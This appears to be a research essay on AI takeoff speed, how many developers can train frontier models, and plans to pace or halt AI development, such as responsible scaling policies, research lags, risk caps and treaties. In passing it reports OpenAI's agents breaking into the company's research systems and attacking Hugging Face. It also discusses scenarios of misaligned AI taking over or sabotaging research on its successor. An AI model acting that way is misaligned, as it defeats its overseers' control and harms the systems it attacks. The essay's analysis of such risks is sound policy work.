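OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. At a pace of 14 points a year, Epoch AI's index would have risen about one point less if all progress at the frontier had stopped for that long. The pauses gave OpenAI time for repairs, but they were too short and too limited in scope to change the overall pace much.

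Before any of this happened, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves much less than all of them slowing down together, which might explain why a company would want this condition. But the condition can also release the company from pausing when competition is close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

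The policy still contains thresholds that are supposed to trigger a response. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of the work. By November, Cotra read METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a separate report on where the company stood.

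OpenAI's rules give it similar discretion. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that when a model reaches the highest level of hacking ability, the rules call for a halt to further development until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI itself decides when it has met that condition. It placed GPT-6 Astra at that level on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

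On 29 September, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

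## Data on how many groups can train frontier models

The White House accord covers all three companies that have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but not the Chinese developers a few months behind them. The number of groups that can train frontier models depends on how far behind the leader a group can be and still count.

### Counting the developers

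Nobody can count the groups able to train AGI, because it isn't clear that anyone has trained an AGI. The nearest substitute is to count the developers whose published models match the best models of an earlier date. The first three rows of the table give these counts, based on Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The last row uses computing power instead.

| Threshold | 1 September 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
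|---|---|---|---|
| Had held the top score at some point since GPT-4's release | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Matched the top score of six months earlier | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Matched the top score of a year earlier | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Had trained a model with at least $10^{25}$ operations | No count | 12 (June 2025) | No count |

The number of developers within six months of the frontier stayed at five, but the group changed. In 2024 it was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. In 2026 it was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba. xAI missed the threshold by 0.07 points, far less than the margin of error, and Meta and DeepSeek missed it by about one point, so counting eight developers instead of five would be just as reasonable.

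A developer that reaches the frontier may not stay there. Mistral's April 2026 model scored about the same as OpenAI's o1, which was then 16 months old.

The row for computing power gives the number of basic arithmetic operations used in training. GPT-4 took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least $10^{25}$, and could not rule out that another 22 had reached that level. The 33 models came from 12 developers, including Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Many of the estimates are rough. Where a developer had published too little information, Epoch AI inferred the computing power from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known figures, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

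The developers that meet this threshold also differ from those near the frontier. Alibaba has none of the 33 models, but it was one of the five developers within six months of the frontier in September 2025. Aramco has one of the 33 but was far behind the frontier.

As computing power gets cheaper, more models exceed any fixed threshold of training compute. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted two models trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. Epoch AI points out that a law regulating every model above a fixed threshold will cover a growing number of developers unless lawmakers keep raising the threshold.

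People's preferences suggest a leading group of similar size. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists six companies in the leaderboard's top tier in March 2026. Anthropic led fourth-place OpenAI by 22 Elo points and sixth-place DeepSeek by 79. At those gaps, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61 percent. The leaderboard probably makes the companies look closer than they are, because most people's questions aren't hard enough to separate the best models.

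All of these counts leave out unreleased models, such as Anthropic's three, so the leaders may be further ahead than the public scores suggest. The counts also leave out any group that has the hardware and staff to train a frontier model but has chosen not to.

### The rising cost of reaching the frontier

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations. GPT-4 took 68 times as many in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 xAI's Grok 4 took 24 times as many as GPT-4. The largest training runs therefore grew about fourfold a year.

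Spending has grown more slowly than computing power because each operation gets cheaper. According to a September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, spending on the largest training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, and the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. About half of the money goes to chips and the rest to other hardware and energy. If the largest run cost $300 million and the trend continued, the largest run three years later would cost about $4 billion.

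The final training run is also only part of the cost. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic use their computing power. In these estimates, pre-training falls from 67 percent of the total in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent by late 2026, while post-training, in which developers refine the model's behaviour and abilities, rises from about 5 to 55 percent. A newcomer that can pay for one large pre-training run may not be able to afford the work that follows.

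The data centres cost far more than any single training run. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. According to Financial Times figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of about 725 billion dollars for 2026, up 77 percent in a year. Very few others could match that spending. Much of the capacity will serve customers, but the companies can also use it to train models.

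Training with the most computing power does not guarantee the best model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took seven or eight times as much computing power to train as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Both estimates are speculative, but a few-fold error would still leave Grok 4 with the larger figure.

### The falling cost of catching up

Once one group has reached a given level of capability, others can reach it with less computing power. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within a point of GPT-5's score less than nine months after GPT-5 came out, using about a seventh of the computing power.

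Researchers call the improvement in methods behind such savings algorithmic progress. Estimates of how much it reduces the computing power needed for a given result each year include about 3-fold, about 6-fold, and 16- to 60-fold. They differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's older estimate of about 3-fold is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of what developers have gained from post-training. Estimates based on benchmark scores include those gains. The highest estimates are based on the model that reached each level with the least computing power, so they also include the effects of better training data, copying from stronger models, and efforts to save computing power by companies that can't get many chips.

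A few pairs of models with similar scores on Epoch AI's index show how much depends on the comparison.

| Earlier model | Later model with a similar score | Reduction in computing power | Time between them | Equivalent reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Alibaba's Qwen2-72B | 7-fold | 15 months | 5-fold |
| GPT-4o | Google's Gemma 3 27B | 17-fold | 10 months | 29-fold |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7-fold | 8.5 months | 15-fold |
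| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8-fold | 3 months | About 4,000-fold |

The last figure cannot be a rate of progress, because methods did not improve eightfold in three months. DeepSeek probably already knew how to train more cheaply than Anthropic did, or Anthropic had less reason to economise. Any estimate that compares a well-funded leader with a more frugal follower mixes such differences with progress over time.

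The disagreement matters because it changes how long a lead in hardware lasts. If a follower has one $k$th of the leader's computing power and the amount needed for a given result falls $a$-fold a year, the follower catches up with the leader's present level after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln a} \text{ years}$$

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs 25 months to catch up if $a$ is 3, 15 months if it is 6, 10 months if it is 16, and less than 7 months if it is 60. The formula assumes that the follower learns of every improvement and buys no more chips. A follower that does buy more will catch up sooner.

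### How far behind the followers are

Recent models have held the lead only briefly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, but no later model has led for 100. The 17 models that took the top spot after GPT-4, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks. Some of the changes at the top were smaller than the margin of error, so the real leads were probably somewhat longer.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in Epoch AI's analysis of October 2025. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the Chinese average is longer partly because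 it includes earlier years.

The UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. Inc. Russia reports that the American standards institute NIST put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind overall.

A model's measured lag behind the frontier can vary by a couple of months depending on the method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes comparing the model with the leading model that scores just above it, the one that scores just below it, or a trend line through all the leading models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score falls between those of OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5. It came out 8.5 months after GPT-5, 10.4 months after o3-pro, and 9.2 months after Epoch AI's trend line reached the same score. By that trend line, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about five months behind when it came out in July 2026.

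Commentators disagreed even about the direction of change in late 2026. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But small differences mean more near the top of a test. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 of the 100 possible points, 14 percent more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's missed.

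By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicted that Chinese models' lag behind American ones would grow to as much as nine months. On another index, which combines many tests, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47.

### What changes the lag

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, lets a follower skip some of the leader's work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic found nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation. Anthropic attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's design, not from distillation.

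Stronger safeguards against distillation seem to have slowed some followers. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. A person familiar with the work blamed the safeguards for part of the delay. Z.AI instead released a model built on an existing model a quarter of that size.

Distillation requires a model that someone else has already built, so it helps followers get closer to the leader but not overtake it. It would help them less if the leaders stopped releasing new models, because followers could copy only the last public ones and would then have to make further progress on their own.

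Theft could remove the lag. Someone who steals a model's parameters immediately has the same model, if they have the chips to run it. In 2023 Meta shared the parameters of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. Companies guard their best models far more closely, but in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into its research systems, and the company took days to notice.

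Staff can take methods with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and OpenAI's former chief technology officer founded Thinking Machines in 2025. Thinking Machines matched GPT-5's score in July 2026, less than a year after GPT-5's release. Movement from the United States to China is more limited. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to research cited by Qian. Leading Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power for experiments. But a few people can make a large difference, and Moonshot's chief executive is one of those who went back to China.

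For years the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for some overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some data centres already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

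Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all overseas access. If each major model came out five months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3 did, Moonshot's best model just before each new release would be 11 months behind on a six-month cycle and 17 months behind on a 12-month cycle.

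Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation hurt developers sooner than limits on remote computing power do. Developers use other models' outputs mostly in post-training, he said, which produces the smaller releases between flagship models. Limits on remote computing power hinder the large pre-training runs behind new flagships.

Chinese chips could replace some of what the developers lose. Z.AI and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to use its processors. But Huawei's forthcoming chip performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Moonshot is also looking to rent capacity in Europe. The evidence that the new rule will lengthen the lag is mainly forecasts by analysts and unnamed insiders, and the rule took effect too recently to have affected published models.

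### Whether a slower takeoff would leave fewer groups

The index shows how many developers reached a fixed level over time. The table's counts include the original developer. None of this data shows what a slowed takeoff would do, because there hasn't been one.

| Time since release | Developers at GPT-4's level | Developers at GPT-5's level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 3 |
| 9 months | 1 | 7 |
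| 12 months | 2 | 10 |
| 24 months | 9 | Not yet known |

If the ability to train AGI spreads in the same way, a six-month takeoff would end with a few developers able to train one, and a two-year takeoff with ten or more. This supports the argument that followers use a longer takeoff to catch up, and counts against the claim that a slower takeoff by itself leaves fewer groups able to train AGI. But apart from the controls on chips for China, nobody was trying very hard to stop developers from reaching the level of GPT-4 or GPT-5, and governments might try much harder with AGI.

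The table may also overstate how quickly followers would catch up during a slowdown. Ten developers reached GPT-5's level within a year, while the leaders were releasing better models that others could distil and learn from. If the leaders had stopped at GPT-5 and published nothing more, some of the ten would probably have taken longer.

The closest thing to a test of whether faster progress leaves followers behind came in September 2024, when the first reasoning models were released and the index began rising faster. If it does, the leading group should have shrunk. But the number of developers within six months of the frontier stayed at five, and the number within seven points of the top score fell from seven to five and then rose to six. This is weak evidence that speed makes little difference, at least over this range. Investment in AI also rose sharply over the same period, and could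 have helped followers keep up when they would otherwise have fallen behind.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Governments have limited the spread of a dangerous technology before. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four countries had them when he spoke, and nine have them today.

Controls helped keep the number of nuclear states low. Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and only three of today's nine nuclear states (India, Pakistan and North Korea) are thought to have built their first weapon after that. International inspectors check that civilian reactors don't supply weapons programmes, and exporters agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. The United States also protected allies such as South Korea and pressed them to give up their own programmes. But the difference between Kennedy's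 figure of 25 and today's nine doesn't measure how well the controls worked, because many countries never wanted the bomb and his figure was a warning rather than a careful forecast.

Nuclear non-proliferation is the best historical support for the hope that governments could use extra time to stop more groups from building AGI. Governments took 23 years to get from the first bomb to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only about six countries had nuclear weapons by then. They would have less time with AI if it kept spreading as it has so far, since nine more developers reached GPT-5's level within 12 months.

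The nuclear controls also relied on a physical bottleneck. Someone who knows how to build a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium for each one, and making these takes large plants that are hard to hide. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but companies sell them by the million for ordinary uses. The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability also falls several-fold a year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. And because a trained model is a file, a thief who copies an AGI needs only enough chips to run it.

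## Plans, scenarios and expert surveys on slowing a takeoff

Many plans for AI would limit how fast the leading developers improve it, as well as who has it, whereas nuclear controls limited who had the bomb. Limiting the speed works only if people can partly choose how fast a takeoff happens.

### Starting early in order to go slowly

In early 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives some of the reasons. The company expected a slower takeoff to be easier to make safe, and wanted to learn from releasing steadily more powerful systems. It also thought developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

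Short timelines leave less time to prepare. If a slow takeoff were equally likely whether it started early or late, a late start would be better. OpenAI's position therefore holds only if an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, and the time gained during the takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it.

The main reason to expect an early start to help is overhang. Suppose the computing power available for training grows fourfold every year. Developers who use all of it increase their training runs fourfold each year. If they stop for three years while chip factories keep running, the first developer to resume could increase its training run 64-fold in a single step. There was already a lot of slack in 2023, when a final training run cost around 40 million dollars and the largest technology companies were worth around a trillion. Supporters of an early start wanted developers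 to use up this slack gradually, while AI was still weak. They also thought coordination would be easier among the few Western companies then at the frontier.

Time during a takeoff might be worth more than time before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and governments can write rules for something they have seen. As a rough calculation, suppose better chips and better methods contribute equally to progress, and a six-month pause stops only the improvement in methods. Developers then resume with six months of unused chip improvements, which saves them three months later. The pause adds six months with today's AI and removes three months with more capable AI, so it is worthwhile only if a month with the more capable AI is worth less than two months now.

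The argument against building up an overhang also depends on the assumption that large, sudden steps are dangerous in themselves. Gan's single-developer model does not include this danger.

Critics replied that OpenAI could choose to start early but could not choose a slow takeoff. One commenter compared the possibilities using invented numbers. If takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, moving faster lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. If overhang matters a lot and alignment is only moderately difficult, moving faster raises the chance from 5 to 50 percent. If the two cases are equally likely, moving faster raises the average chance from 3 to 25 percent. The result reverses if we add a third, equally likely case in which safety researchers need the time before takeoff and moving faster cuts the chance from 60 to 10 percent.

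Other critics noticed that the argument recommended what OpenAI already wanted to do, and thought that the release of ChatGPT had intensified the race. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's statement to a hypothetical one in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

### What has happened to OpenAI's premises

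Western companies are no longer the only developers near the frontier. In September 2026, two of the five developers within six months of it were Chinese, so an agreement among Western companies alone would leave out some of the developers that would need to slow down.

Overhang has mostly changed form rather than disappeared. Companies have used up much of the slack by spending far more on data centres, but many of those data centres serve customers, and a developer could switch some of that capacity to research. This would allow a sudden acceleration even if nobody built another chip.

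Progress has been fairly gradual, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI came to expect AGI to arrive through steady improvement instead of one breakthrough. It is less clear whether the takeoff will be slow, because AI now speeds up AI research. OpenAI still describes the speed as a human decision, and Fortune (2026) quotes it as saying that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

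The premise that time is worth more during a takeoff has held up best. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how alignment goes wrong. This supports OpenAI's view of when time is valuable, but Amodei concludes that developers should now go slower.

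### Four ways to slow American developers

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways the US government could do this domestically.

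| Option | What companies would have to do | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, including unreleased ones, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Use perhaps 70 percent to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish | Most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less dangerous |
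| Lag on research models | Do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Stay below a monthly level of risk, as judged by outside assessors | The judgments are subjective, and companies will press for favourable ones |

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest measure, then use either the minimum shares or the lag as a step towards the risk cap. It considers the risk cap the best option if governments carry it out well, because companies could go faster when they had good evidence of safety and would have a reason to choose safer designs, even less efficient ones.

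The minimum shares would leave only 5 percent of computing power for making models more capable. A company might get around this by calling its ordinary research "safety research". The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish what they do with the safety share, so that a company that used it to improve its models would be paying for research that also benefits every competitor. But if a company had to publish everything, it might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make those experiments less relevant to the models it builds. The group therefore suggests starting the safety share at about 5 percent, letting companies keep some of the work secret, and raising the share once the rules work.

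The lag would do more to prevent one misaligned AI from training another. If a model were capable of sabotaging research, the company would have to wait nine months before using it to help build its successor. The public would also get to use new models before the company used them for its own research. The rule would slow AI progress a lot if AI is improving quickly, but only a little if it is improving slowly, because nine-month-old models would then be almost as good as new ones. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly could accept the lag without expecting much harm from it.

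### How much risk and how much time

The AI Futures Project illustrates the risk cap with an example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A good risk cap would lower that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment and gives these figures, which Gan's models also use, only as an example.

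The group says that a total risk of 40 percent allows each of three companies to run a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. That figure is right if the takeoff lasts 18 months. Over 30 months, the same monthly risk would bring the total to about 60 percent. Six companies that each ran a 1 percent monthly risk for 18 months would have a combined risk of about 66 percent, if their failures were independent. To keep the total at 40 percent, regulators would have to tighten the monthly limit whenever the takeoff got longer or another company reached the frontier.

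The other important judgment is how long the United States could slow down before China overtook it. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It thinks much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that Americans discovered. Slowing American companies would therefore slow China too, though by less.

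This makes pacing less likely to add new groups, at least for a while, than a comparison of speeds alone would suggest. Security could matter as much as speed. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon after they build it. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing research while rushing to improve security could even lengthen the American lead at the most dangerous stage.

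Its staff agree that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median estimates for when companies will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether pacing should begin sooner. An early slowdown would delay the start of the takeoff more than it would lengthen the takeoff. By OpenAI's 2023 reasoning, delaying the start is less valuable than lengthening the takeoff, but a government that waits may change its mind or recognise the danger too late.

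### How many groups the scenarios assume

The same group had explored a slowdown in *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading American company finds evidence that its best AI is misaligned, while a Chinese rival is close behind. In the race ending, the company carries on and misaligned AI takes over the world. In the slowdown ending, the company stops relying on the suspect AI and trains a safer one. The US government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to move other American companies' computing power to the leading one.

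The slowdown in *AI 2027* therefore begins by reducing the number of American groups at the frontier to one. The leader can spend time on safety because it has its former rivals' hardware. But China is still competing, so the delay has to be short. The few people who oversee the American project also gain enormous power.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group published in 2026, relies instead on an agreement between countries. The AI Futures Project expects such an agreement to provide years, and potentially decades, of extra time, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone. The plan would make all AI research public. This would make cheating easier to notice and give companies less reason to compete on research, but it would also let everyone else learn how to train advanced AI. The number of groups able to train AGI would then depend almost entirely on how many had the chips.

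Under the plan, governments would control chips in two ways. They would modify data centres to run existing models but not train new ones, and they would arrange for each side to be able to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement collapsed. The group added the second measure because of overhang, the stock of chips that countries accumulate during a long agreement without using them to improve AI. A collapse could then set off a very fast takeoff, with more groups ready to join it than before.

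*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* show that a slowdown needs a way to deal with rivals, whether by merging them, staying ahead of them or bringing them into an agreement. They are scenarios, so they are not evidence that either kind of slowdown would work.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September essay takes the name and much of the aim of the employees' letter. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI began improving much faster in the summer of 2026, largely because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet. He believes "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment.

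He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which lets outsiders verify a slowdown but doesn't cause one. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the second would require the US government to exempt the companies from competition law. For the third, Amodei suggests a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He compares this limit to the Cold War treaties on nuclear missiles and considers it barely possible.

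Amodei also wants to keep followers from using a slowdown to catch up. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. His plan therefore includes separate measures to keep the number of groups down rather than relying on a slower pace to do so.

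*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable and proposed principles for an American law. Its most direct limit on takeoff speed is a waiting period. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could extend the wait, and could block a model that passed a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety.

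If a takeoff required six such models in a row, the five waits between them would add at most 10 to 15 months. The delay would be shorter than that, because research with older models would continue. A developer could reduce the number of waits by making larger jumps between models, but this would reduce the benefit of small steps. If the law counted only very large improvements, a developer could avoid it by making a series of smaller ones.

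Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait. It also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller internal research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. Embedded evaluators could answer part of this objection if the company let them see the schedule and the research.

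### Objections from both sides

Some critics think Amodei's plan does too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company determined to write a misleading one. He also thinks Amodei overstates the danger of China catching up, and wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. If Amodei says no, China isn't his real reason for objecting to a pause.

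Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He said companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. This might prevent some misuse, but a company that kept using its best models for research could go through the whole takeoff at full speed. Outsiders would also have less warning.

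Others reject slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to do so because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. A government that thinks a slowdown is meant to keep it behind has little reason to join, and the chip controls Amodei proposes make that suspicion harder to dispel. But without such controls, a slowdown would let more groups catch up.

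Some business founders have a similar suspicion about the companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who says that rules only the largest laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories shut out newcomers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but a newcomer would face the rules as soon as it reached the frontier. This barrier is an advantage for anyone who wants fewer groups to be able to train AGI.

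### A worldwide halt

In 2025, researchers at MIRI proposed a much stronger measure, an international treaty to halt further AI progress. According to Carlsmith's essay on restraining AI development, they assume that the United States and China would both join and press other countries to join. If the treaty worked, no group could lawfully train AGI, and there would be no takeoff while it lasted.

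How long a treaty pausing AI development would have to last depends on what people do with the time. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers are intelligent enough to solve alignment, so they want to use the time to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it involves changing biological brains. He would rather use AI for alignment research, which might need only a few years but would require the treaty to let some AI research continue.

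A halt may also provide only a few years. Governments can find large data centres, but they would have much more trouble detecting a small team improving its training methods. Carlsmith uses a rate of progress in methods near the low end of the range for recent years. Even at that rate, a secret project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in about four and a half years. He expects methods to improve more slowly during a halt because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but AI could speed up the research.

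Ending a halt safely is another problem. Within one country, a company can show its plans to a regulator that keeps them secret from competitors. An international regulator would probably employ people from rival countries, so an American developer that explained why its next model was safe might also teach China how to build it. If secret projects got hold of the explanation, each approval would bring more groups closer to AGI. Countries could avoid this by never approving anything, but then they would give up the benefits of safe AI and have to maintain the halt forever.

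### How slowing down could backfire

Carlsmith supports serious efforts to slow AI development. He also gives several ways in which they could do more harm than good:

- An international slowdown could concentrate power, especially if countries merged their AI projects or one country enforced the rules by military force.
- Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states.
- People would remain exposed for longer to other dangers that safe superintelligence might reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.
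- A badly designed slowdown could cause a political backlash without making AI safer.
- Progress held back for years could arrive all at once, in a society that had not adapted to it.

Carlsmith gives rough numbers for the third of these. He puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent and the average person's annual risk of death at about 0.75 percent. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. His threshold is lower than Bostrom's, partly because Bostrom assumes that people face a 2.5 percent risk of death each year.

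These numbers are for an ideal slowdown that everyone joins and that ends at the right time. With a real slowdown, Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power and about losing ground to authoritarian states. Avoiding both is hard, since keeping rivals out tends to concentrate power and letting them in gives up some of the lead.

A single cautious company avoids most of these dangers, but can't achieve much. Carlsmith says it can either slow down until its rivals are about to overtake it, or drop out of the race and fall behind. Amodei, quoted by Freedom Bunker, said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that slowed down until its lead was gone would typically gain a few months. One that dropped out could use its resources for safety research and publish the results, but the companies still racing would determine how fast the takeoff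 went.

### What AI researchers expect

In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 AI researchers. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 60 percent for 30. Most researchers thought a takeoff of less than two years was unlikely, but they answered before ChatGPT came out and before AI did much AI research.

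AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent preferred slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. Those five years might come before any takeoff, so someone who wanted both short timelines and a slow takeoff could reasonably have answered "faster".

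The 2023 question also told people to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This makes the answers easier to interpret, but it rules out one developer slowing down while others catch up. Neither question asked how many groups would be able to train AGI, so a researcher could have preferred slower progress while expecting it to increase that number.
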